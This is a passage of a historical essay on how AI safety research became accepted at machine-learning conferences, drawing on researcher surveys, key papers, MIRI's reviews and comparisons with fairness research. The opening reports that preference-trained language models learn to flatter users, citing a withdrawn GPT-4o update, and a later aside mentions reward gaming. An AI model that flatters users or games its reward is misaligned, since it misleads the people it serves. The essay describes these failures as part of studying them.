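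Modern language models can also fail in a similar way to the robot hand. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their choices learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model praised and agreed with users excessively. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Preference learning made language models much more useful, but it trains them to win approval even when that doesn't serve the user.

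### What the papers said about existential risk

All the conference papers cited Omohundro, Bostrom or both, and none argued that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. They differed in how openly they raised the subject.

Orseau and Armstrong mention superintelligence to offer a counterexample to a common fear. The CIRL paper has one sentence on the "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity", which cites *Superintelligence* and also mentions that the work is useful for existing systems. *The Off-Switch Game* is the boldest. It opens with a warning about thinking machines from a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing, and it suggests that its two players could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all AI systems. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, then mention only "recent concerns about misalignment",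 citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*.

The researchers' employers linked the preference work to safety more directly in public. OpenAI announced it as a step towards safe AI and said it planned to collaborate further with DeepMind on "long-term AI safety". DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presented the work as the first result of the two companies' joint research on technical AI safety.

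*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) appeared at NIPS as a reinforcement-learning paper. Its keywords in the NIPS listing include robotics, control, game playing and preference learning, but not safety, and none of the three reviewers mentioned safety. One reviewer praised the experiments and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. Another thought it was a trivial extension of earlier methods, and the third found it sound but "rather incremental".

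The third reviewer also asked how agents trained on simulated preferences could sometimes beat agents trained on the real reward, and did not accept the explanation that the learned reward was smoother. The conference version by Christiano and colleagues offers two more possible explanations that are not in the preprint: the scale of the rewards and a setting that encourages exploration.

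## How far opinion and publication changed

The reviewers who accepted the preference-learning paper in 2017 did not have to consider safety, so an accepted paper is weak evidence of what the field believed. Measuring that required surveying a broad sample of machine-learning researchers, then repeating the survey a few years later. AI Impacts, the project Katja Grace runs, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and a separate team asked similar questions in 2019.

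### Five surveys of conference authors

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015 and collected answers between 3 May and 28 June 2016. By then the open letter and the first grants were a year old, but *Concrete Problems* came out only that June, so the survey roughly shows opinion before the technical papers appeared. The invitation did not mention the subject, which made people with strong views on AI risk less likely to be overrepresented among the respondents.

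Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated part of the earlier survey in the autumn of 2019. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2022 and a much larger one in October 2023, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The most recent answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main figures, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each AI Impacts survey.

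| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate | Meaning of "safety research" | Want it prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% | Work mainly meant to reduce AI's risks, not to improve its capabilities | 48% |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018, and some from 2015 | 524 | 17% | Making systems robust, trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions | 68% |
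| 2022 | Half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016, with an extra example for some respondents | 70% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues in 2023 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | AI Impacts' series question | 72% |

The six venues are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, two general AI conferences and a journal. Surveying more venues probably matters little, because where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held much the same opinions as the other respondents.

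Nearly all the change came before 2020. In 2023, 1,329 people answered the question about safety research, which gives a margin of sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the rise from 69% to 70% could easily be chance, but the rise from 48% to 70% could not. In 2016, 48% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, 41% wanted about the same priority, and only about one in nine wanted less.

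### The change of definition in 2019

Zhang and colleagues warned that a change of wording might partly explain their result. The 2016 survey defined AI safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond any risk reduction from making the systems more capable. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks. For 2019, after consulting safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. They also asked how much AI safety should be prioritised "relative to today", whereas the earlier question asked what society should prioritise.

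An engineer who wants robot vacuum cleaners to stop falling down unfamiliar stairs, and who thinks talk of extinction is silly, could reasonably have answered "about the same" in 2016 and "more" in 2019 without changing their mind. The 2019 wording counted the engineer's own work as safety research, which the engineer would want more of. Under the 2016 wording, the same work might have counted as ordinary product improvement, and the list of examples included existential risk.

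In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts returned to the 2016 definition and still found 69% support, which largely rules out the new wording as the cause of the roughly 20-point rise over six years. The timing of the rise is less certain. If the broader definition inflated the 2019 figure, support under the original definition might have been 55% or 60% that year and kept rising until 2022.

Grace and colleagues also ran a small experiment on wording in 2023, giving some respondents the old list of examples and others the same list plus research on detecting and reducing bias in AI models. The answers did not differ significantly, which suggests that adding one example has little effect. But both groups saw the same core definition, so the experiment did not test the effect of the much looser 2019 description.

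A further difficulty with all the surveys is that "more" means more than at the time of asking. Very few people worked on AI safety when Grace first asked, but by 2024 several large companies employed whole teams. Someone who wanted a fixed, modest amount of safety research in 2016 should have stopped answering "more" once the field reached that size. If respondents knew roughly how much research there was, a steady 70% means that the amount they considered adequate kept growing, but many of them may not have known.

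### The people who did not reply

Between 79% and 90% of the people invited did not take part. If $r$ is the response rate, $p$ the share of respondents who want more safety research and $q$ the share of non-respondents who do, then the share among everyone invited is

$$r\,p + (1 - r)\,q.$$

For 2023, $r$ is 0.15 and $p$ is 0.70. If the 85% who didn't reply held the same views as the 2016 respondents, $q$ would be 0.48, the true figure would be about 51%, and most of the apparent rise would disappear. The comparison between years holds only if people who reply resemble people who don't, or differ from them in roughly the same way in each survey.

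*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of authors who had not responded. The non-respondents had been in the field for 11.1 years on average, compared with 8.6 for respondents, and had about 65% more citations. Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents were less cited, and more likely to work at universities. Both teams considered the differences too small to worry about, and in 2016 seniority did not predict when people expected human-level AI. The seniority gap still matters for credibility, because senior researchers chair conferences and sit on hiring committees, and their approval counted for more.

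None of these comparisons can detect the most obvious bias, which is that people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. The organizers kept the invitations vague to limit this bias, and in 2023 everyone could claim a $50 reward, which should have attracted people with no opinion on AI risk. The organizers also had an interest in the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 survey, and all three wanted the subject taken seriously. The questions and most of the breakdowns are public, so readers can at least judge the wording.

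### An important problem for somebody, some day

A better test of credibility is a question that describes an actual safety argument. AI Impacts showed some respondents Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you what you ask for instead of what you want, and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. The share who chose one of the top two answers rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, and the share who placed it among the most important problems in the field rose from 5% to 13%. The two papers label the second-highest answer slightly differently, as "important" and "very important", so the comparison may not be exact.

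The share of researchers who rated the problem harder than other problems in AI also rose, from a third in 2016 to 57% in 2023. This may be partly because most researchers had by then seen a chatbot follow an instruction in a way the user didn't want.

In 2016, however, 63% of respondents thought that working on Russell's problem at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 still did not generally consider it more valuable than other work. A researcher can believe that the argument is right, want society to fund more people to work on the problem, and still carry on with computer vision. Ng took roughly this position at the NIPS symposium in 2015.

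The surveys also covered his belief that advanced AI was remote, with a question about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents collectively gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey, according to Grace and colleagues' corrected figures. The date then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and, according to Portfolio, to 2042 in the newest one. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research rose by 20 points even though researchers did not expect advanced AI much sooner. Support hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date moved 13 years earlier.

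The dates themselves are not very reliable. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation would be automated, instead of every task, the collective answer was 2098. That was 56 years later than the answer for tasks, even though the two events are nearly the same.

### Familiarity, and the word "safety"

People can want society to do more about AI safety without knowing anything about it. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how familiar they were with the topic, and the average answer was moderate. Only 3% had never heard of it, and 15% called themselves very familiar, which the survey described as having worked on the topic. Because the definition of AI safety included robustness, those 15% would have included many people who studied adversarial examples but had never read Bostrom.

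In 2025 Severin Field tested knowledge more directly by asking 111 AI experts whether they had heard of particular concepts. Most agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only about a fifth had come across instrumental convergence, the main step in Bostrom's case for existential risk. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. This could be because people who don't know the concepts are more complacent, or equally because people who already worry about a danger read more about it. The sample was small and self-selected.

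The experts had, in effect, accepted that researchers should take risks seriously without encountering instrumental convergence, the argument that safety writers considered central. One would expect this if they had learned about the subject from papers like *Concrete Problems*, which left that argument out.

Some people in the field thought machine-learning researchers were less receptive to safety work than the surveys suggest. Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2021 revision of the *Concrete Problems* agenda, wrote with Thomas Woodside in 2022 that "safety" and "value alignment" were still "toxic words" among machine-learning researchers. In the same year, 69% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey said they wanted more "AI safety research", the term used in the questionnaire.

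The survey results and Hendrycks and Woodside's impression can both be true. An anonymous respondent risks nothing by ticking "more", whereas a doctoral student who puts "value alignment" in a title may get a reviewer who thinks it is science fiction, and one hostile reviewer in three or four can be enough to get a paper rejected. Hendrycks and Woodside gave no count, and they were writing for people who wanted tactical advice on influencing the field. But they submitted papers as part of their work, so they had reason to notice which words caused trouble. Credibility consists of decisions about whether to accept a safety paper, hire its author or let a student write one, and the surveys included no questions about those decisions.

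### Counting papers

Publication counts come closer to measuring such decisions. In an early statistical study of publication records in 2020, Mislav Juric, Agneza Sandic and Mario Brcic found a significant increase in AI safety research from 2015 onwards. The timing matches the letter, the grants and the first workshops. But AI research as a whole was growing very quickly in those years, so almost any subject within it would have shown a rise.

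The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022 and that the yearly number roughly quadrupled. Safety had become a normal research subject, but these articles still made up only about 2% of AI research.

Any such figure depends heavily on how the person counting defines "safety". In Krakovna's count of the 35 papers at the 2019 workshop in New Orleans, four plausible definitions give four very different totals.

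| Subjects that count as safety | Papers | Share of the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 | 14% |
| Also safe reinforcement learning and interpretability | 13 | 37% |
| Also adversarial examples, other robustness work and verification | 32 | 91% |
| Also fairness and privacy | 35 | 100% |

Depending on how safety is defined, either one-seventh of the workshop's papers or all of them are about safety. This ratio can't be applied directly to AI research as a whole, because the organisers had asked for safety papers of every kind. But if the ratio for the whole field were at all similar, a reported share of 2% could mean well under 1% by the narrowest definition.

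Keyword searches add their own errors. A search for "safety" among the NIPS keywords would miss *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which probably did more than any other paper of its time to bring safety research into commercial products. A search for "alignment" would return unrelated papers, because the word also describes matching images to captions or one strand of DNA to another. Since about 2022, researchers have also used "alignment" for nearly any method of making a chatbot follow instructions, so a rising count partly reflects the popularity of chatbots.

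The counts support the modest claim that safety papers became much more numerous after 2015 but were still a small part of the field in the early 2020s. They can't show how much of the growth was new research and how much was older work under a new name. Open Philanthropy had already raised this doubt about the 2015 grants.

### Safety in the conference programmes

An author who submits a paper to a large machine-learning conference has to choose a subject area from a list, and the organisers use the choice to help find reviewers. In 2015 an author with a paper about off switches would have had to file it under reinforcement learning or something similar. By 2025 all three leading conferences listed a subject area that suited it.

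NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR classified safety differently. NeurIPS listed it as an example within an area on the social and economic aspects of machine learning, together with fairness, privacy and interpretability. ICML put it under trustworthy machine learning, with robustness. ICLR had an area for alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and other societal considerations, so "alignment", a term from MIRI's research agendas, now appeared on the official form.

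A listed area matters more to an author than a workshop does, because its reviewers have asked for papers of that kind. A student no longer has to rely on a specialist in game-playing agents to see the point of the work. A new area is also a different sort of evidence from a survey, since organisers add one when they expect enough submissions to need it.

Subject areas are less useful for counting safety papers. A total for ICLR's category would mix papers on biased hiring tools with papers on deceptive agents. It would also miss safety papers that researchers submitted under reinforcement learning or language models, where they might find more suitable reviewers. No conference gave safety its own area. Organisers grouped it with other concerns about the responsible use of technology, which many safety researchers in 2015 would have found odd.

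### Extinction

Opinion barely changed over seven years on the argument that originally motivated the field. The surveys asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the table, "explosive progress" means that technological progress speeds up dramatically worldwide, which is close to what I. J. Good predicted in 1965.

| Median estimate of the chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
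|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The typical answer in 2016 was a 5% chance, which is far from negligible. At the time, most safety researchers still thought the field dismissed them. Many machine-learning researchers may have privately given the danger some weight before it was respectable to study it.

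Researchers' estimates of the risk varied widely. In 2022 and again in 2023, AI Impacts asked them directly for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% both times, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to about 16%. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points in both years, so researchers were not converging on a shared view.

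The first visible change came in the survey of December 2024. Portfolio reports that the median answer to this question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. People asked for a probability usually choose a round number, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The rise may be real, but it was smaller than "doubled" suggests. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median and the same number of answers, 1,489.

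Critics have questioned whether such numbers mean anything. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent who completed the survey answered questions about extinction-like outcomes in two different ways, and that four wordings produced similar results. This shows that the answers are stable, but not that they are accurate. Grace and colleagues mention a study of the general public in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. If such people were more likely to reply, the published figures are too high.

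The missing replies could also bias the figures in the other direction. Companies at the forefront of AI publish less at conferences than they used to, so a survey of conference authors probably includes too few of their staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the companies. Even safety specialists with company experience disagree widely. In video interviews described by SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, while Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%. The interviewers found their subjects through personal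 contacts, so these numbers only illustrate the range of views.

A broad survey about "catastrophe" would not settle the disagreement either, because the term can include losses of a size that humanity has survived many times. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

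Most researchers also worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main concern. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how far people's fears about future AI came from misunderstanding AI research. Of the respondents, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", as LeCun and Etzioni might have done in 2015.

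Judging by the available data, machine-learning researchers changed most in accepting safety as a subject. Support for giving it more priority rose from just under half of respondents to about 70%, and the conferences added it to their submission forms. Researchers' views on extinction changed least. Their estimates varied as widely in 2023 as the year before, and the only recent shift comes from a survey that nine in ten invitees did not answer.

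## Whether publishing caused the acceptance

Safety papers began to pass peer review in 2016, and by 2019 most respondents to a survey of conference authors wanted more safety research. The papers may have contributed to this support, but other developments in the same few years could also have raised the subject's standing: well-known scientists endorsed it, donors funded it, neural networks became far more capable, and students who already worried about AI began to publish. The papers may also have been partly a result of the change.

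| Explanation | What one would expect to see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published work on defined problems | Researchers accept the subject once they have papers to judge | From mid-2016 |
| Senior endorsement and money | Its standing improves before there is much research to read | During 2015 |
| Progress in AI | Interest rises when AI looks closer, or when safety methods become useful | In jumps, as after the language models of 2020 |
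| Students who were already worried | Acceptance grows gradually as they start to write, review and organise | Several years after LessWrong began in 2009 |

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, *Concrete Problems* came out in June, and Russell launched the Berkeley centre in August, so a rise in acceptance in 2016 or 2017 would fit almost any of these explanations. Colleagues may also accept a subject as legitimate without wanting to work on it themselves. David Krueger dates the start of legitimacy to around 2016 and the surge in popularity to after 2020, and the two changes may have had different causes.

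### The case for the papers

Krueger recalls that *Concrete Problems* and the first safety workshop at a leading conference gave the subject some legitimacy. Before then, other researchers had often mocked him. Afterwards, a stranger at a conference would ask what he worked on, hear that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, call it cool, and go back to talking about computer vision. Krueger found these conversations surreal and felt people were treating him like a cult member. But without having to share his fears, they were treating safety as another research specialty, which is roughly what credibility means.

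Amodei and the attendee at the Pittsburgh workshop, who both described the reception of *Concrete Problems* in 2016, also thought it had won over mainstream researchers. All three witnesses wanted safety research to succeed, and none could know how it would have fared without the paper.

The history by Burden et al. gives the clearest example of how publishing could draw in people with no prior interest. It describes a move after 2014 from largely theoretical work to experiments, and then to benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing methods. One benchmark was *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, an agent must navigate around hazards in three dimensions, and SafeLife measures side effects in a grid of patterns that grow and change by simple rules. Standard algorithms did badly on *AI Safety Gridworlds* and Safety Gym. A low score on a public test gives any researcher something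 to improve, whatever they think of superintelligence, and Burden et al. report that the benchmarks have already led to better ways of limiting side effects.

However, Safety Gym and SafeLife came out in late 2019, too late to explain the earlier rise in support. Burden et al. credit *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning with attracting people and money to the field, and do not single out conference papers. Their chapter supports the claim that defined problems made the research easier to join, but not that publishing started the field's growth.

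Peer review may also have mattered less than restating the problems clearly. *Concrete Problems*, which participants mention most, was a preprint when Etzioni praised it. The CoastRunners boat became a standard example through a blog post. If a clear statement of the problem was enough, safety researchers could have avoided months of waiting for reviewers.

Preprints and blog posts could not fully replace accepted papers, though. Doctoral students need accepted papers to get jobs, and professors are more likely to let them work on a subject that produces such papers. But reviewers' willingness to accept safety papers is part of what credibility means, so an acceptance at NIPS in 2016 was already an example of the change. It could have caused only what other people did afterwards.

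### What endorsement could do before the papers

The best sign that the subject's standing improved before the papers is an email Krueger wrote in early 2015, before *Concrete Problems* and the NIPS workshops existed. The email opened an argument with Yoshua Bengio on their research group's mailing list, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. In it, as reproduced in his *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

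Krueger wrote this at the time, so hindsight can't have affected it, as it may have affected the rest of his memoir. But he was a master's student trying to persuade his supervisor, so he had a reason to make the field sound more reputable than it was. In the same message he complained that the document attached to the letter lacked urgency, and guessed that this was deliberate, to win wider support.

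Endorsement also influenced some audiences less than others. Krueger remembers that deep-learning researchers around him dismissed Stuart Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. They looked to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who had all signed the letter but still played down the danger. Bengio went from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid and saying that a few people should probably think about it. Krueger says this happened quickly but gives no date, so it is impossible to tell whether the letter, the papers or Bengio's arguments with his own student changed his mind.

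Conference rules also limited the influence of famous names. NIPS hid authors' names from reviewers, so Russell's reputation could not officially help *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reviewer could have found the preprint and seen who wrote it, but would still have had to justify the score on the paper's merits.

### Language models and useful alignment

Progress in AI could have helped by making dangerous systems seem less remote or by making safety methods useful.

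The first happened to Krueger himself in late 2012, when he watched Hinton's online course on neural networks and concluded in one afternoon that human-level AI was a couple of decades away rather than at least a century. The surveys provide little evidence that this was common, because support for safety research rose while researchers' forecasts for advanced AI barely changed.

Krueger makes a stronger case for usefulness as the cause. He was surprised by how few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offered the deep, unsolved problems that scientists usually enjoy. In his account, practical safety research gained ground slowly for several years and then surged from 2020, because language models needed it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had many abilities that only a skilled user could bring out. Given a question, such a model may produce five similar ones,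 as if completing a quiz, instead of answering. Training on human preferences corrects much of this, and a company can then sell the model to people who know nothing about AI.

Krueger says that for a while, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had this conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he went to, and it reminded him of the early days of deep learning. Within a few years, researchers who had dismissed alignment came to see it as a central technical problem, though most still denied that it threatened human survival. From 2021, and more so in 2022, he noticed established professors becoming worried about extinction.

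People who seek out a known safety researcher at a conference are not a representative sample, so his conversations probably overstate how widespread the interest was. The order of events still seems right. Publications on AI safety multiplied while most researchers continued to think extinction was unlikely, as one would expect if the methods had attracted them.

Usefulness can't explain the acceptances of 2016 and 2017, because nobody was selling chatbots trained on human preferences then. It also isn't independent of publishing, since the useful method came from a safety paper. But somebody else might well have developed the method for language models without that paper. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers had called it a trivial extension of earlier work, which suggests that other people could have come up with the idea.

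The surge has also continued after safety researchers lost interest in conferences. Transformer reports that many now post their results on preprint servers or LessWrong and skip peer review. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they had given him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Students no longer seem to need peer review as a reason to join the field, whatever it did for the subject in 2016.

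### Students who arrived worried

Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of extinction, and others soon followed. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how a student typically joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and chooses a career to match. Christiano and Krakovna were still students when they went to Puerto Rico.

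This helps explain who wrote the early papers and ran the workshops. It doesn't explain why reviewers who had never read LessWrong accepted the papers. New arrivals could, however, have changed the survey results without changing anyone's mind. Let $w$ be the share of respondents in 2022 who had entered the field since 2016, and $x$ the share of those newcomers who wanted more safety research. If the older researchers still answered as the 2016 respondents had, then

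$$48(1 - w) + xw = 69.$$

If half the respondents were newcomers, 90% of them would have had to want more safety research, or about 80% if two-thirds were newcomers. The first figure looks too high to be likely. The second is conceivable because machine learning grew very fast in those years, but newcomers' views would still have had to differ greatly from those of earlier researchers. Comparing the answers of people who entered the field before and after 2016 would show how much of the rise came from newcomers.

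### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI's mathematical work is a partial test of whether publishing caused the acceptance, because it had funding and dedicated staff but mostly did not appear at machine-learning conferences. In its technical research agenda, MIRI argued for theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy found this work so hard to evaluate that it organised its own review. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured work by its newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about programs that reason reliably about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as anonymous outside reviewers. Its technical advisers, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt,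 also wrote reviews, and Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on the research agenda.

Both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

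MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions. It also argued that two of the papers had led directly to a better result, logical induction. If reviewers couldn't see the importance of those papers, MIRI said, either it had explained them badly or their importance was hard for anyone to judge from the papers alone.

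Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. For example, each ticket in the market might pay $1 if a particular distant digit of π, one that would take too long to compute, is a 7. If these tickets always cost 20 cents, a trader who noticed that about one digit in ten is a 7 could sell them and make an average of 10 cents on each. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of these tickets would therefore have to approach 10 cents. The result is elegant, but few machine-learning researchers were working on the question it answered, and it was a theorem with no neural-network experiments.

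Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives one outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of the institute's work as a main reason for the larger grant. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical, however, because of the balance of its advisers' opinions.

MIRI's mathematics stayed outside the machine-learning conferences and won little standing there, but this is weak evidence that publishing mattered. The reviewers who read the papers were unimpressed, so NIPS would probably have rejected them. The one paper whose outside reviewer found it technically impressive, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, had appeared at a conference on software that checks mathematical proofs, an established subject whose experts could tell whether the work was difficult. It is only one paper, but it suggests that a defined problem and a qualified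 audience mattered more than being at a machine-learning conference.

The reviews are imperfect evidence. The four advisers had just published a rival list of problems, and MIRI's results were hard for anyone to judge quickly. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some researchers dismissive of it or afraid to be associated with it, so the content of the work was not the only obstacle.

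It is clearer that money alone was not enough. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, more than the roughly $1.1 million a year from the Berkeley centre's first grant, but its mathematics did not gain a good reputation among computer scientists. Some of MIRI's other concerns were much better received. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with an important part in publicising and sharpening the problem of value alignment, and Russell's group at Berkeley got papers on that problem and on off switches into NIPS and IJCAI. The group had restated these concerns as small games that reviewers could check. But it also had more experience of machine learning and a famous professor, so the comparison can't show how much the restatement helped.

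### Fairness research

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms also held workshops in these years, without help from *Superintelligence*. They met at NIPS in 2014, a year before "Algorithms Among Us". NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* gives the reasons for the 2014 workshop: machine learning was influencing decisions in employment, healthcare, education and policing, and a report commissioned by President Obama had warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate.

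In February 2018 fairness researchers opened their own conference at New York University. FAT* (2018) described it as building on the success of the FAT/ML workshop and expected more than 450 people, including policymakers. The conference sold out and accepted 25% of submissions, according to the next year's call for papers. The peer-reviewed papers in *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (Friedler and Wilson, 2018) include one on discrimination in targeted online advertising. The second conference had a separate track for law, policy and the humanities. The workshop also continued, and FAT/ML (2018) announced its fifth meeting for Stockholm in July 2018.

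Fairness researchers therefore gained respect by much the same route, which is some evidence that workshops and checkable papers can establish a new subject. But they had advantages that safety researchers lacked. Their problem already affected people who applied for jobs or loans, so it could not be dismissed as remote, as AI safety had been when it was compared to overpopulation on Mars. A government report had also confirmed that the problem deserved attention. These advantages may be why fairness researchers had their own conference a little over three years after the NIPS workshop, when safety researchers were still meeting in workshops.

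Both subjects may also have benefited from a change in how machine learning was used. Researchers whose programs only sorted photographs for competitions had little reason to think about harm, but that may have changed once companies used such programs to drive cars or screen job applicants. If so, interest in the consequences of machine learning would have grown in the mid-2010s even if safety researchers had published less. The comparison with fairness can't rule this out, because both subjects rose at the same time. A better test would be a subject whose researchers published well at these conferences and still failed to win acceptance.

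Safety researchers have since considered a journal of their own. *An Alignment Journal* argues that existing journals and machine-learning conferences serve some parts of alignment research but leave significant gaps. If this is right, the conferences accepted the alignment work that suited them, and the rest still lacks suitable reviewers.

### What the dates can separate

Researchers accepted safety as a legitimate subject before language models made it profitable, so its usefulness explains its later popularity much better than its earlier legitimacy. Funding alone was not enough to win acceptance, as MIRI's experience shows. The students' worries explain why many people wrote safety papers, but not why reviewers accepted them.

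Published work is much harder to separate from endorsement, because the endorsements helped to produce the papers. Musk gave his money after the open letter, a grant from that money supported Christiano while he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Amodei had assessed proposals in the same grant round. The surveys can't separate the two, because even the earliest came after the letter and includes any effect it had. A comparable survey from 2014 would have provided a baseline.

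Restating the problems is still the most plausible explanation for why reviewers accepted safety papers, since reviewers had to judge a particular paper, not an open letter. Studying rejections would test this better than another opinion survey. If endorsement made the difference, reviewers before 2015 should have objected to safety as a subject, and later reviewers should have stopped objecting, even to vague papers. If the restatement made the difference, vague papers should have kept being rejected. ICLR, one of the three leading conferences, publishes its reviews of many rejected papers, so some of the necessary records exist for the later years.

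## What the strategy cost, according to its critics

Safety researchers got papers accepted by writing about problems that reviewers could check, and critics think this hurt the field. Some, mostly insiders, regret that researchers stopped mentioning extinction, or that safety methods helped companies build stronger systems sooner. Others think the field still worries too much about extinction and knows too little about discrimination, accident investigation or outside review. No single change would satisfy everyone. For example, dropping existential risk altogether might please some ethics researchers but would dismay David Krueger.

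### Leaving out extinction

Krueger calls the version of AI safety that entered mainstream machine learning "sanitized". He recalls that even in the early 2020s, researchers who feared extinction would drop hints and watch a colleague's reaction before saying more. He thought this taboo was holding back awareness of the danger, and in 2023 he initiated the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

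Such a taboo could last even though the median respondent to the 2016 AI Impacts survey already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose six of the ten people in a laboratory worry privately, but each will speak up only after hearing two colleagues do so. Nobody speaks, and all six may think they are alone. A paper about practical problems, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, gives them no reason to start, but a public list of famous people who share their worry does. This is only a plausible mechanism, because the AI Impacts surveys had no question about whether people had kept quiet.

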